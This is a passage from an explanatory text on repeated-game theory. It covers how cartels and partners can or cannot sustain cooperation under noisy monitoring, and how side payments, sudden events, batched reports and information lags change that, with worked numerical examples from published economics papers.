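If the firms pay only each other, t₁ + t₂ = 0, so the payments drop out of the condition. A shift of future advantage from one firm to the other also drops out, because it raises one of v₁ and v₂ by as much as it lowers the other. The remaining condition is the one for a cartel whose members each produce Q/2 and punish low prices by making both firms worse off. Such a cartel has too many false alarms, as the previous section showed.

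Sannikov and Skrzypacz's Proposition 2 therefore rules out collusion in the limit for every public equilibrium without randomized choices, including those in which the firms act differently. Corollary 1 extends this result to firms that can sign binding contracts for payments to each other that depend on the price. Their upper bounds for the two-firm market also hold for such firms.

### Taking turns

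The firms could also take turns as monopolist. One produces 1/2 while the other produces nothing, and then they swap. This seems to solve the attribution problem, because the monopolist already produces the quantity that earns it the most, so only the idle firm has an immediate reason to overproduce. If the price is suspiciously low, the firms can blame the idle one and let the monopolist stay on longer.

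The monopolist then wants a low price, because a lower price makes it more likely to stay the monopolist for longer. It can push the price down by producing slightly more than 1/2, which barely reduces its profit because profit is nearly flat around its maximum.

The idle firm could sell its first unit at a price of 1/2, so deterring it takes a penalty of about 1/2 for each unit the price falls. If the monopolist receives this penalty, it does best to produce 3/4. The idle firm stays idle as agreed, but the price drops to 1/4, lower than under open competition.

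Taking turns doesn't change the firms' combined temptation to overproduce. When they split the monopoly output, each gains 1/4 per extra unit. When they take turns, the idle firm gains 1/2 per extra unit and the monopolist gains nothing. Any reward that offsets the idle firm's temptation creates an equal temptation for the monopolist.

### Paying an outsider

Payments to a third party, unlike payments between the firms, reduce the cartel's total profit. Suppose each firm signs a contract to pay a large sum to a third party whenever the average price falls below a cutoff. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that if the sum is unlimited, the firms can come as close as they like to the full monopoly profit for any period length. The firms do this by setting an extremely low cutoff and an extremely high payment, which applies Mirrlees's ruinous penalty from the previous section to both firms at once.

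However, the payments would be far larger than any firm could afford. If the firms in the two-firm market make decisions daily, the cutoff must be more than ten standard deviations below the normal price for them to earn even as much as they would by competing. At that cutoff, deterring cheating takes a payment of more than 10²⁰ times a firm's annual profit.

With any fixed limit on what the firms can pay per period, collusion again becomes impossible as Δ shrinks, because false alarms become too frequent. The same happens if the firms start with finite wealth and can pay only what they have. At a given period length, payments to outsiders can still help somewhat, because they allow a harsher punishment than the loss of all future profit.

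### When the monopolist can't produce more

Taking turns failed because the monopolist could push the price down by overproducing. If its factory is already running at full capacity, it can't.

Suppose neither firm can produce more than 1/2, the monopoly output. In odd periods firm 1 produces 1/2 and firm 2 produces nothing, and in even periods they swap. At the end of each period, the idle firm receives a payment equal to 1/2 times the market price, which is everything the producing firm earned.

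The idle firm's income is this payment plus whatever it earns by cheating, which together equal the industry's revenue. That revenue is highest when total output is 1/2, so the idle firm does best by producing nothing. The producing firm breaks even if it runs at capacity, and expects a loss if it produces less, because it still owes the price of 1/2 units. It would gain by producing 3/4, as in the failed scheme, but it doesn't have the capacity. The firms together earn the full monopoly profit of 1/4, and no price wars occur.

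The firms don't need a court to enforce the payments. Sannikov and Skrzypacz cap the price used in the formula at ten standard deviations from its mean and raise the payment slightly within that range to compensate. In the two-firm market with daily decisions, a firm could then owe at most about 0.009 for one day. If refusing to pay ends the agreement, the firm loses future profits worth about 0.139 at a discount rate of 10 percent, so it pays.

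Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that this solution needs capacity limits, unequal outputs and money. Without capacity limits, Corollary 1 applies. If the firms produce equal amounts below the competitive level, both have spare capacity and want to use it, so only value burning can restrain them.

The need for money is more surprising, because in repeated games between patient players a promise of future advantage often works almost as well as cash. The idle firm can gain an amount of order Δ by cheating for one period, but this shifts the price by only about √Δ standard deviations. To deter cheating, the payment must therefore vary by an amount of order √Δ with the ordinary ups and downs of the price. Sannikov and Skrzypacz argue that the largest difference in future payoffs that the firms can credibly promise each other shrinks much faster than √Δ, so a longer turn as monopolist is too small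 a reward when periods are very short.

Ordinary rising costs don't open the same loophole. If producing q costs c(q), the two firms' gains from an extra unit add up to

P′(Q)Q + 2P(Q) − c′(q₁) − c′(q₂).

Collusion is impossible for small Δ if this sum is positive at every pair of outputs that would earn the firms more than competing would. Proposition 4 shows that the sum is positive at all such pairs if the cost of an extra unit rises with output at a steady or slowing rate. At full capacity, that cost jumps to infinity and the sum becomes negative.

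A partnership example in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's 2010 paper shows a similar limit. Two partners each choose whether to work, and both see a continuous, noisy stream of revenue. Each earns 2 if both work and 0 if neither does. If only one works, that partner loses 1 and the other earns 4. To get both to work, each partner's stake in the revenue would have to rise by at least two thirds. Balanced payments can raise one partner's stake only by cutting the other's equally, so the partners can't enforce joint work when they act very often.

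They can, however, get one partner to work at a time. This requires raising the worker's stake by only a quarter. The other partner's stake falls by the same amount, but that partner is already idle, so having less reason to work doesn't change its effort. Patient partners who take turns can therefore average close to 1.5 each, three quarters of what they would earn if both worked. Without capacity limits, the price-setting cartel could not do the same because its monopolist was free to produce more.

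### Products that differ

Firms may be able to tell which of them overproduced if their products are different enough to have separate prices. Sannikov and Skrzypacz sketch a market with two noisy signals, one for each firm. Each firm's output affects its own signal with weight α and its rival's with weight 1 − α. If α is 1/2, both signals depend only on total output, as before. If α is 1, each signal depends on one firm alone, like the meters at the start of this section.

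When α is between 1/2 and 1, the firms can learn who cheated from the difference between the signals. If firm 1 produces one unit too much, this difference shifts by 2α − 1, but its noise stays the same. At α = 0.55 the shift is 0.1, a tenth of what it would be at α = 1, so the firms need payments that respond ten times as strongly to the same difference. Ordinary noise then causes large swings in what each firm owes. If the firms compensate each other with future advantage, these swings are harmful because the firms' combined payoff tends to be lower when one of them is far ahead.

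Sannikov and Skrzypacz offer only conjectures about this market, which they don't analyze in full. They expect schemes in which the firms always act alike to become worthless as Δ shrinks, for the same reason as with identical products. They also expect that, for a fixed discount rate, schemes that treat the firms differently achieve less and less as α approaches 1/2. If they are right, slightly different products would do little for a cartel, but it might try to make its products very different to monitor its members.

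### Hidden prices and public sales

Many cartels sell to industrial buyers at privately negotiated prices, so the members see each other's sales more easily than each other's prices. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004) studied this case in *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*. In their model, firms secretly set prices for a fixed number of customers, and each firm's sales become public. Customers choose partly at random, but a firm that undercuts its rivals tends to win more of them.

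Two firms might agree to start a price war whenever either one's market share is suspiciously large. Suppose there are ten customers, each equally likely to choose either firm, and a war starts if one firm wins eight or more. Each firm has a 5.5 percent chance of winning that many, so the chance of a war is 10.9 percent. Now suppose firm 1 secretly cuts its price a little, which raises its chance of winning each customer to 51 percent. Its chance of winning eight or more rises to 6.2 percent, but its rival's falls to 4.8 percent, so the chance of a war barely changes, rising to 11.0 percent.

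For very small price cuts, the two effects cancel exactly. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that punishments that treat all firms alike can't sustain any collusion here, however patient the firms are. Making the price war harsher doesn't help, since undercutting slightly barely changes the probability of a price war. The failure therefore has a different cause from the one in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's market, where a price war can support collusion if the firms act slowly enough. The proof assumes that total demand is fixed, and a small amount of collusion is possible if demand responds slightly to prices.

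Side payments solve the problem, because a firm that undercuts raises its own market share and lowers its rival's. A high share for firm 1 therefore suggests that firm 1 undercut and firm 2 did not, so one rule can deter both. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's scheme, each firm pays an amount z for every unit it sells, and the other members share the money equally. With two firms, taking a sale from its rival costs a firm the z it must pay and the z it would have received. Both firms therefore set prices as if each unit cost them an extra 2z, and they can reach the price they want by choosing z. If they sell equal amounts, the payments cancel and they keep the whole profit.

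The firms must be patient enough that a firm winning every customer would still rather pay what it owes than return to competition. They must also know each other's true sales. The lysine cartel, which made animal-feed additives, compared its members' sales figures with agreed quotas, and the citric acid cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' reports.

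## Why do sudden events support cooperation when continuous noise does not?

When players act quickly and see only their joint result through continuous noise, value burning destroys more value than cooperation creates. But Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed in 1991 that value burning can sustain cooperation, however quickly players act, if evidence arrives as sudden events that cheating makes more frequent.

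### Accidents

Suppose two partners run a workshop. Each earns 1 a year if both work hard. A partner who slacks off while the other works hard earns 1.5. If both slack off, each earns 0, the one-shot equilibrium payoff. In the notation of the earlier sections, π is 1 and g is 0.5. Neither partner can see how hard the other works, but both see the workshop's accidents. Accidents happen at random times, on average λ = 1 a year if both work hard and μ = 3 a year if one slacks off.

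The partners agree that after each accident they will hold a lottery, and with probability x they will stop cooperating for good. Let v be each partner's average yearly payoff under this agreement, so that at a discount rate of r the agreement is worth v/r. Accidents end it at a rate of λx a year, which gives

v = π − λx(v/r).

A partner who slacks off gains g a year and raises the rate at which the agreement ends by (μ − λ)x. The threat is just strong enough if

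g = (μ − λ)x(v/r).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's formula:

v = π − g/(ℓ − 1), where ℓ = μ/λ.

This is the earlier formula for the cost of false alarms, except that ℓ is now the likelihood ratio of a single accident. In the workshop ℓ is 3, so each partner earns 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75 a year.

The formula doesn't include the period length, because an accident is three times as probable under cheating whether the partners decide daily or hourly. It doesn't include the discount rate either; less patient partners have to break up after a larger share of accidents. At a discount rate of 10 percent, breaking up after one accident in 30 is enough to deter cheating, so honest partners stay together for 30 years on average. If every accident ended the partnership, the threat would be too weak only at a discount rate above 300 percent.

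Accidents don't help if slacking off raises their rate from 1 a year to no more than 1.5, because false alarms would then cancel out all the gains from cooperation. If accidents never happened while both partners worked, there would be no false alarms and each partner would earn the full payoff of 1. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* likewise notes that players who always act alike can cooperate fully if bad news reveals cheating perfectly.

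### New clients

Now suppose the workshop has no accidents, but sometimes wins a new client. This happens three times a year on average if both partners work and once a year if one slacks off, so λ is 3 and μ is 1. These are the same two rates as before, but the event is now good news.

The partners can't use a new client as a reason to reward themselves, because they already earn the most that the agreement can offer. They can only punish the absence of new clients. In a period of length Δ, no client arrives with probability e^(−3Δ) if both work and e^(−Δ) if one slacks off. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore e^(2Δ), and the best payoff for patient partners who always act alike is

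v = 1 − 0.5/(e^(2Δ) − 1).

With yearly decisions, the payoff is 0.92. A year without a new client has a probability of 5 percent if both partners work and 37 percent if one slacks off, so it is fairly strong evidence of slacking. With quarterly decisions, the payoff is only 0.23, because a quarter without a new client is weaker evidence, with probabilities of 47 and 78 percent. Once periods are shorter than about 0.2 years, or ten and a half weeks, the partners can't gain anything by cooperating.

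The table compares the two workshops at a discount rate of 10 percent, assuming the partners use the best test for each period length and punish by permanently ending cooperation.

| Decisions per year | Each partner earns if the news is accidents | Each partner earns if the news is new clients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 52 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 365 | 0.78 | 0 |
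| Limit for very short periods | 0.75 | 0 |

The chance of a day without a new client is 99.2 percent if both partners work and 99.7 percent if one doesn't. Because such a day is weak evidence of slacking off, the partners can deter it only if they end the agreement with a probability of at least 2.5 percent after each day without a new client. Nearly every day is such a day, so even partners who both work would break up after about 40 days on average. The partners in the other workshop break up with a similar probability after each accident, but they have only one accident a year.

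Like the firms with a noisy price, the partners can't judge only the yearly total if they act daily. If the first client arrived in February, neither would have any reason to work for the rest of the year.

### Why even accidents become less useful

The payoff in the accident column also falls, from 0.997 to 0.75. With yearly decisions, the partners can overlook up to five accidents in a year. If both work, six or more happen only about once in 1,700 years, compared with about once in 12 years if one slacks. The partners can therefore deter slacking with almost no false alarms.

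With daily decisions, the equivalent would be to react only to several accidents on the same day. But even if one partner slacks off, two or more accidents happen on only about one day in 30,000. That is too rare to deter a day of slacking off, which would have to raise the chance of a breakup by about 1 in 5,700. The partners therefore also have to punish single accidents, which have a likelihood ratio of only about 3.

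Sannikov and Skrzypacz compare the gain from cheating with the chance of punishment when periods have length Δ. The gain from cheating for one period is of order Δ, while the chance of two events in that period is of order Δ². Since punishments are limited, a penalty for double events becomes too unlikely to deter anyone when periods are short. A penalty for single events can still deter cheating, because their probability is also of order Δ.

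With accidents in the workshop, the chance of a false alarm is always half the amount by which cheating raises the chance of punishment, so it shrinks in proportion to Δ. With a noisy Brownian price, the chance of a false alarm shrinks more slowly, at about the rate of √Δ.

### When both kinds of news arrive together

Most players see both kinds of news. In an example from Sannikov and Skrzypacz's 2010 paper, members of a chemicals cartel can follow the futures price of their product almost continuously. Occasionally they also find out which supplier a large customer has chosen, and they may learn more from one such decision than from months of price movements.

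Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that when news combines continuous (Brownian) noise with sudden (Poisson) events, and periods are short, players lose almost nothing by using each part in only a few simple ways. The Brownian part is useful only for transferring value between players, but players can use sudden events both to transfer value and to burn it.

Players also gain little from combining the two kinds of news, for example by punishing an accident more severely if revenue was low that day. An accident in the workshop is three times as probable when a player cheats, and one day's revenue is such weak evidence that it would barely change what the players should conclude.

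The best transfers are also roughly proportional to the continuous signal. When players compensate each other with future advantage, they usually lose a little in total, and the loss grows with about the square of the transfer. One large transfer therefore causes a greater loss than many small ones that give the same incentives. Cash payments don't cause this loss.

These limits hold at any discount rate. Sannikov and Skrzypacz also show that in nearly all games, patient players who act often can get as close as they like to any payoffs within the limits.

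### Three businesses with the same profits

Sannikov and Skrzypacz illustrate the difference with three hypothetical businesses that have the same expected payoffs as the partnership in the previous section. On average, each partner gets 2 if both work and 0 if neither does. If only one works, the worker gets −1 and the idle partner gets 4. The businesses differ only in how the partners learn about their results.

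| Business | What the partners see each year if both work, one works or neither works | Most that patient partners can average when they act often |
|---|---|---|
| Many small customers | Continuous revenue averaging 16, 10 or 2 | 1.5 each |
| A few large clients | On average 8, 5 or 1 separate sales | 1.5 each |
| A long-term contract with occasional losses | On average 0.25, 3.25 or 7.25 separate losses | 1.83 each |

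The business with many small customers is the case from the previous section, in which the partners can only take turns working.

In the business with a few large clients, a partner who stops working while the other continues gains 2 and reduces sales from 8 a year to 5. To deter this, each sale would have to bring each partner a future reward of at least 2/3, but they can't both be rewarded at once because they are already cooperating fully. They can still cooperate by taking turns. If only one partner works, each sale can move future advantage worth 1/4 from the idle partner to the working one. A worker who stops saves 1 but loses four transfers a year, worth 1 in total, and so has no reason to stop. Good news therefore has some value for players who act differently from each other, although it doesn't help fast-moving players who always act alike.

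In the business with occasional losses, a partner who stops working gains 2 a year, as before, but raises the rate of losses from 0.25 a year to 3.25. The partners can deter this if each gives up future payoffs worth 2/3 after every loss, for example by both stopping work for a little over four months, because the three extra losses a year then cancel the gain. If both work, a loss happens only once every four years on average, so the punishment lowers each partner's average payoff by 0.25 × 2/3 = 1/6 a year, from 2 to about 1.83. With a likelihood ratio of 3.25/0.25 = 13, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's formula gives the same payoff, 2 − 2/(13 − 1).

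*Continuous-Time Games with Imperfect and Abrupt Information* (Bernard, 2024) extends this analysis to players who can change their actions at any moment and may be impatient. When such players get the best payoffs available to them, they use transfers based on continuous news to provide as much of the needed incentives as possible. They burn value after sudden events only to provide the remaining incentives.

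The more impatient the partners are, the smaller the loss they can threaten, because the future is worth less to them. In the business with occasional losses, the future is worth 1.83/r to each partner, so they can threaten a loss of 2/3 only if the discount rate r is below 2.75, or 275 percent. Bernard notes that players who are too impatient may be unable to do better than the one-shot equilibrium, even with informative events.

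One of Bernard's examples is a climate agreement. Countries can continuously follow each other's industrial production and the concentration of greenhouse gases, but neither proves that a particular country has broken its promise. Occasionally they also see a separate event, such as the opening of a coal power plant or the passage of an environmental law.

### Cheating that makes results more erratic

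Continuous noise can also reveal cheating if cheating changes how much the signal varies. A bakery that stops weighing its dough may still produce loaves of the right average weight, but their weights will vary more.

In Fudenberg and Levine's 2007 game between one long-lived player and a succession of short-lived ones, the players therefore punish any result too far above or below normal.

Suppose again that π is 1 and g is 0.5, and that cheating raises the signal's standard deviation by 10 percent. A result more than three standard deviations from the mean, using the standard deviation under honest play, is then about 2.4 times as likely under cheating. The ratio is 4.4 at four standard deviations and 9.6 at five. These ratios stay the same when periods get shorter, because the standard deviations under honest play and cheating shrink by the same proportion.

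In this case, flexible actions make cooperation easier. With daily decisions and a discount rate of 10 percent, a cutoff of four standard deviations deters cheating and yields a payoff of 0.85. A cutoff of five would yield 0.94, but results that extreme are too rare to deter a whole day of cheating. If the long-lived player decides every 45 minutes, it gains so little from cheating for one period that a cutoff of five is enough to deter it. As periods get even shorter, the players can keep raising the cutoff, and the payoff approaches 1.

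Cheating is harder to deter if it makes results less erratic. A fund manager who invents returns instead of investing, for example, may report suspiciously smooth results. The most incriminating results are then those near the average, which honest players produce all the time. The likelihood ratio for these results is at most about the honest standard deviation divided by the dishonest one. With the same π and g, that ratio must exceed 1.5 for fast-moving players to gain anything by cooperating, and they can never cooperate fully.

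Fudenberg and Levine assume that players see only the total at the end of each period. If they could watch every movement of a Brownian signal, they could measure its variability almost immediately by adding up the squares of many tiny changes, and would notice if it changed. Sannikov and Skrzypacz therefore assume that players' actions affect only the signal's average.

### When many small events look like noise

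Strictly speaking, a market price or a company's revenue changes one transaction at a time rather than continuously, so one could argue that all economic news is Poisson news and that the impossibility result never applies.

The workshop example suggests why this doesn't restore cooperation. Suppose accidents become more frequent but each is less informative, so that a year of slacking off always raises their number by two standard deviations. With honest and dishonest rates of 1 and 3 a year, the partners earned 0.75. If the rates are 4 and 8, the likelihood ratio of an accident falls from 3 to 2 and the payoff falls to 0.5. If they are 16 and 24, the ratio is 1.5 and the payoff is zero. The partners still learn about as much over a year, but no single accident is strong enough evidence to justify a punishment.

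Sannikov and Skrzypacz expect the same in general, though they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. If each event carries very little information, burning value after it is about as wasteful as with Brownian news, even when periods are so short that they almost never contain two events. How wasteful it is depends on how strongly a single event suggests cheating.

*Repeated Games with Frequent Signals* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) shows that the answer can also depend on what the small events are and how many of them players see at a time. In its model, each period's signal is the total of several events, such as sales, and both the events and the decisions become increasingly frequent.

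If each event has only two possible outcomes, such as selling a car or not, the Brownian result holds under the paper's assumptions. The average and the variability are then linked. As the events become smaller and more frequent, the honest and dishonest totals end up with the same variability, so the long-lived player can do no better than its one-shot payoff.

With three possible outcomes, this link disappears. In an example from Fudenberg and Levine, a customer buys nothing, one unit or two units. If the firm behaves well, the probabilities are 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. If it cheats, they are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Average sales are almost exactly the same in both cases, but sales vary more when the firm cheats.

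If the players see each customer separately, any quantity other than one unit is twice as likely when a player cheats. With π = 1 and g = 0.5, the players can then sustain a payoff of 0.5. If they see only the total for two customers, they can punish only totals of zero and four, which are each four times as likely under cheating, and the payoff rises to 0.83. With three customers, the ratio is 8 and the payoff is 0.93. If the number of customers per period keeps growing as the periods shrink, the best payoff approaches 1.

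In all these cases, sales over any fixed period look more and more like the same Brownian path, but the firm's best payoff can be anywhere from 0.5 to almost 1. Each purchase is as informative as before and the number of purchases grows, so cheating leaves more and more evidence.

Seeing only totals can also weaken the evidence of cheating. Suppose customers of an honest firm buy a single unit 10 percent of the time and otherwise buy nothing or two units with equal probability. If the firm cheats, they buy a single unit half the time. A single-unit sale is five times as probable under cheating. But if the players see only the total for two customers, the strongest signs of cheating are totals of one and three, which are only 2.8 times as probable under cheating. The payoff falls from 0.875 to 0.72.

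Fudenberg and Levine construct a sequence of games in which almost full cooperation survives even though the honest and dishonest signals have the same variability in the limit. Cooperation survives because the difference in variability disappears slowly enough for the players to keep using it. A Brownian model of such a market would wrongly predict that cooperation fails. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that the Brownian model is safest when the signal is itself continuous or adds up events with two outcomes. In other markets, one has to find out how the signal arises.

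In *Repeated games with asynchronous monitoring of an imperfect signal*, Fudenberg and Olszewski (2011) let the short-lived players observe the signal at different, random times. This can change the limits for Brownian news but not for Poisson news.

These complications don't affect events that are rare and individually informative. Fudenberg and Levine give failed surgery, a bad drug reaction and an airplane crash as examples, and recommend modeling them as Poisson events instead of as part of a noisy total.

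## How do delayed reports and slower actions restore cooperation?

Players who act often would like to judge each other on a long stretch of evidence. They can't if they see the evidence as it arrives, because each adjusts to the early part before the rest is in. The remedy in Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's 1991 paper is to keep the evidence from everyone until the stretch is over.

### One threat for many days

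Suppose two partners decide every day whether to work, and each day ends in success or failure. A day fails with probability 0.2 if both work and 0.3 if one slacks off. Let the payoff from cooperation, π, and the gain from slacking off, g, both be 1. Failure is only 1.5 times as likely when one partner slacks off, so ℓ is 1.5 and the loss from false alarms, g/(ℓ − 1), is 2, twice the payoff from cooperation. If the partners see each result the same evening and always act alike, they can't cooperate at all.

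Suppose a bookkeeper records each day's results but shows them to both partners only every fourth day. Patient partners should then punish only if all four days failed. This happens with probability 0.0016 if both worked throughout, and 0.0024 if one of them slacked off on a single day.

One day of cheating still makes four failures only 1.5 times as probable, so the evidence against a one-day cheat is no better than before. The partners benefit because one threat now covers four days. On Tuesday neither partner knows whether Monday failed, so the threat still deters slacking. If they knew Monday had been a success, the threat would no longer deter them for the rest of the batch.

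A partner can't beat this rule by slacking off on several days, because each further day adds more risk than the one before but brings the same gain. Two days of slacking raise the chance of four failures to 0.0036, and four days raise it to 0.0081.

The general result takes two equations. Let p be the chance that a day fails when both partners work, q the chance when one slacks off, and n the number of days between reports. After n failures in a batch, the partners stop cooperating for good with probability x. Slacking off on the first day raises the chance of n failures by pⁿ⁻¹(q − p). The threat is just strong enough if

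(1 − δ)g = δⁿxpⁿ⁻¹(q − p)v.

On later days the punishment is nearer, so the same threat is more than enough. The partners' average payoff is

v = (1 − δⁿ)π + δⁿ(1 − xpⁿ)v.

Together the equations give

v = π − g/[(ℓ − 1)(1 + δ + … + δⁿ⁻¹)].

For patient partners, the sum in the brackets is close to n, so the loss from false alarms falls to about 1/n of what it was. In the example, each partner earns about 1 − 2/n, which is still zero with reports every two days but about 0.5 with reports every four days. As n grows, these earnings approach the full payoff of 1, provided that the partners also become more patient.

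Delaying reports also helps when the news is good. In the workshop that sometimes won new clients, partners who decided daily and always acted alike couldn't cooperate. If an accountant handled the sales and told them about new clients only once a year, they could cooperate by punishing a year without new clients, and each would earn about 0.74 at a discount rate of 10 percent.

Firms that meet in several markets can make a similar saving without any delay. *Optimal collusion under imperfect monitoring in multimarket contact* (Kobayashi and Ohta, 2012) studies two firms that each make a yes-or-no decision in every market. In the best scheme in which the firms always act alike, their total loss equals the loss from the most tempting market. If each of four identical markets would cost them 0.5 on its own, they lose 0.5 in total instead of 2.

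### The price in patience

Because four failures are so rare, slacking off for one day raises their probability by only 0.0008. To deter it, the partners must be able to threaten a loss 1,250 times as large as one day's gain. The most they can threaten to take away is the whole future of the partnership, so that future must be worth at least that much. The table shows what this requires.

| Reports arrive every | Chance that every day fails although both work | Each patient partner earns | Highest yearly discount rate at which the threat is strong enough |
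|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20% | 0 | – |
| 2 days | 4% | 0 | – |
| 3 days | 0.8% | 0.33 | 48% |
| 4 days | 0.16% | 0.50 | 15% |
| 6 days | 0.0064% | 0.67 | 0.8% |
| 10 days | 0.00001% | 0.80 | 0.0015% |

Hardly anyone is patient enough for the last row. Partners who get reports every ten days and discount at an ordinary 10 percent a year need a less demanding rule. They can end the partnership with a probability of about 27 percent after six or more failures out of ten. Each then earns about 0.61, which is less than 0.80 but more than with reports every four days.

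If the delay between reports is too long, no rule can sustain cooperation. Even if the report were perfectly accurate, a partner could slack off for the whole batch and collect the gain before anyone found out. Cooperation therefore requires rt ≤ ln(1 + π/g), the same limit as under perfect monitoring, except that t is now the time between reports. If π and g are equal and r is 10 percent a year, the limit is just under seven years.

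### The slower of two frequencies

In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's main model, firms see an average price exactly as often as they set output. In a real market, the two frequencies can differ. A refinery may take weeks to change its output while traders quote its product every second, or a firm may adjust its output daily while a statistical office publishes prices once a month. Sannikov and Skrzypacz argue that the slower of the two frequencies is the one that matters for collusion.

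If firms fix output for a month, seeing prices every second gives them no more information than the month's average price. Firms that can change output every day but see only the monthly average also behave as if they chose output once a month. A firm that wants to overproduce by a given total over the month earns most by spreading the extra output evenly, since concentrating it on one day lowers that day's price further. The firm also learns nothing during the month that would make it change its plan.

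In the two-firm market, firms that set output and see prices daily can gain at most 0.002 percent over competing. If they saw only monthly average prices, they could gain up to 6.9 percent, as much as firms that set output monthly.

A firm that sells at the market price can usually work out that price from its own receipts, so withholding a published index would change nothing unless the receipts also came late.

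For the two partners, fixing actions for longer works better than batching reports. If each had to decide for four days at a time, a partner could slack off only for all four days or not at all. Four failures would then be about five times as likely if a partner cheated, and each partner would earn 0.75 instead of 0.5. This difference does not arise in the Cournot market, because a firm that decides monthly can still overproduce by a very small amount.

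### A survey alongside the price

Firms that watch prices continuously and can change output at any moment can still collude if they also get independent evidence at longer intervals. Sannikov and Skrzypacz consider a second signal of total output, such as an industry survey that an outside agency publishes regularly. The firms ignore the price, and they start a price war only after a bad survey.

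An agreement to judge the average price over two days failed because the firms saw the first day's price and reacted to it. With a monthly survey, they can watch the price all month and still have no reason to react, because the survey's errors are independent of the random movements in the price. A low price in the second week doesn't mean the survey is likely to come out badly. If the survey is as accurate as a month's average price, the firms can again gain up to 6.9 percent.

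Surveys can restore cooperation only if the interval between them stays fixed as output decisions become more frequent. A second signal that arrives almost as often as the firms can act is no more useful than the product's price. Sannikov and Skrzypacz give the example of a signal from the price of an input that both firms buy.

### When all news is late

News may also arrive continuously but with a fixed lag, like a live broadcast that runs a few minutes behind. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that this permits some collusion too, no matter how quickly the firms can act.

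Suppose two firms see prices with a one-month lag. In January they restrict their output. During that month they see only December's prices, so neither can learn how January is going. In February they see January's prices day by day, but they compete that month, each producing its Cournot quantity. At the end of February they average January's prices and decide whether to restrict output again in March or start a price war.

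The firms cannot react to January's prices until they see them in February. By then they have nothing to gain by reacting, because January's output is already settled and the Cournot quantity is each firm's best response anyway. They therefore face the same problem as firms that decide once a month, except that the next collusive month is two months away, so they behave as if their discount factor were e^(−2rd), where d is the lag.

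The drawback is that the firms compete half the time. In the two-firm market with a one-month lag, they earn about 2.4 to 3.3 percent more under the scheme than by competing all the time, depending on how harsh a price war they can threaten.

They can avoid the idle months by running two agreements. One covers January, March and so on, the other covers February, April and so on, and what happens under one does not affect the other. *Reputation and Information Lag* (Obara and Bhaskar, 2019) uses this device for a firm that sells to a succession of customers. The firm can make a good product with some effort or a worse one without it, and the quality of each sale becomes public N periods later.

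The two agreements alternate in blocks of N + 1 periods. When a new block starts, everyone has seen all the results from the same agreement's previous block, but nobody saw any of them early enough for the firm to respond within that block. If every product in the block was bad, the customers stop buying under that agreement with some probability. The payoff is the same as with reports in batches of N + 1, so a constant lag of three days is worth as much as a report every four days if the firm is patient enough.

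### Lags of different lengths

Obara and Bhaskar also allow the lag to vary at random. Their formula for the best payoff is

v = 1 − [1/(1 + E)]·g/(ℓ − 1),

where E is the expected wait, discounted slightly, until the first news of any kind arrives. Their draft derives this as an upper limit by an informal argument, leaving out the formal proof, and then constructs an equilibrium that reaches it.

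Under the formula, variable lags can make cooperation impossible even when the average lag stays the same. With the partners' numbers, a constant lag of three days gives E = 3 and a payoff of 0.5. Suppose instead that each result comes out the same evening with probability one half, and six days late otherwise. The average lag is still three days, but the chance that no news has arrived halves with each passing day. E is then only 0.98, the loss from false alarms exceeds 1, and cooperation is impossible. One threat can deter cheating on several days only until the players learn the result of any one of those days.

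If the players also receive the news at different times, they may not know what their rivals have seen. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, show how patient players can still cooperate. Suppose news takes up to six days to reach everyone. The players can treat each day of the week as a separate game, responding on Mondays only to what happened on earlier Mondays. By each Monday, everyone has the news from the previous one. Each of the seven games then works like the original game without lags, but with a lower discount factor. So any payoff that all sufficiently patient players can achieve without lags can also be achieved with lags if the players are patient enough.

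This preserves cooperation despite lags but doesn't use them to improve it. In the two-firm market, the firms would still have to decide whether to start a price war based on each Monday's price alone, and one day's price is poor evidence. The January scheme restores collusion because the firms also pool the evidence from a whole month.

Fudenberg and colleagues extend their result to reports that may take arbitrarily long or never arrive. With two players, they require any report that arrives to be almost perfectly accurate. In another version, the reports can be less accurate, but the players tell each other what they have seen every period and may return to the one-shot equilibrium if their accounts disagree. In both versions, each report must show which period it concerns.

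If all players observe actions perfectly but with fixed delays that differ between pairs of players, patient players can still achieve everything they could without delay, according to *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013).

Noisy continuous signals are harder to use because punishment depends on a cutoff. Fudenberg and Olszewski illustrate the problem with players who see the same signal, each with a tiny separate error. A player whose reading falls almost exactly at the cutoff thinks the other's reading is about equally likely to fall on either side, so it can't predict whether the other will punish. Giving everyone the same report at the same time avoids this problem.

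### Late reports and noisy reports

Less accurate reports generally make cooperation harder, even though ignorance helps in these examples. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that more informative signals enlarge the set of payoffs that players can sustain. One signal is more informative than another, in the sense defined by the statistician David Blackwell, if adding random noise to the first can produce the second.

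Suppose the bookkeeper replaces half of the partners' results with coin tosses. The books then show a failure on 35 percent of honest days and 40 percent of days when one partner slacks off. The likelihood ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.14, and the charge for false alarms rises from 2 to 7. The partners could then cooperate only if they waited more than seven days between reports.

Kandori's theorem is consistent with the benefits of delay because it compares sharper and blurrier signals that arrive at the same time. Besides being sharper, an earlier report lets players learn how things are going while they can still act on it.

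| Arrangement | Partners decide | They see the results | Each patient partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt reports | Daily | The same evening | 0 |
| Long action periods | Every four days | The same evening | 0.75 |
| Batched reports | Daily | Together, every fourth evening | 0.5 |
| Constant lag | Daily | Each one three days late | 0.5 |
| Noisier reports | Daily | The same evening, half of them coin tosses | 0 |

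Missing reports do less harm than garbled ones. If the bookkeeper lost half the results and left those days blank, a recorded failure would still be 1.5 times as probable under cheating, so the charge would stay at 2. The partners would only need to punish recorded failures more severely.

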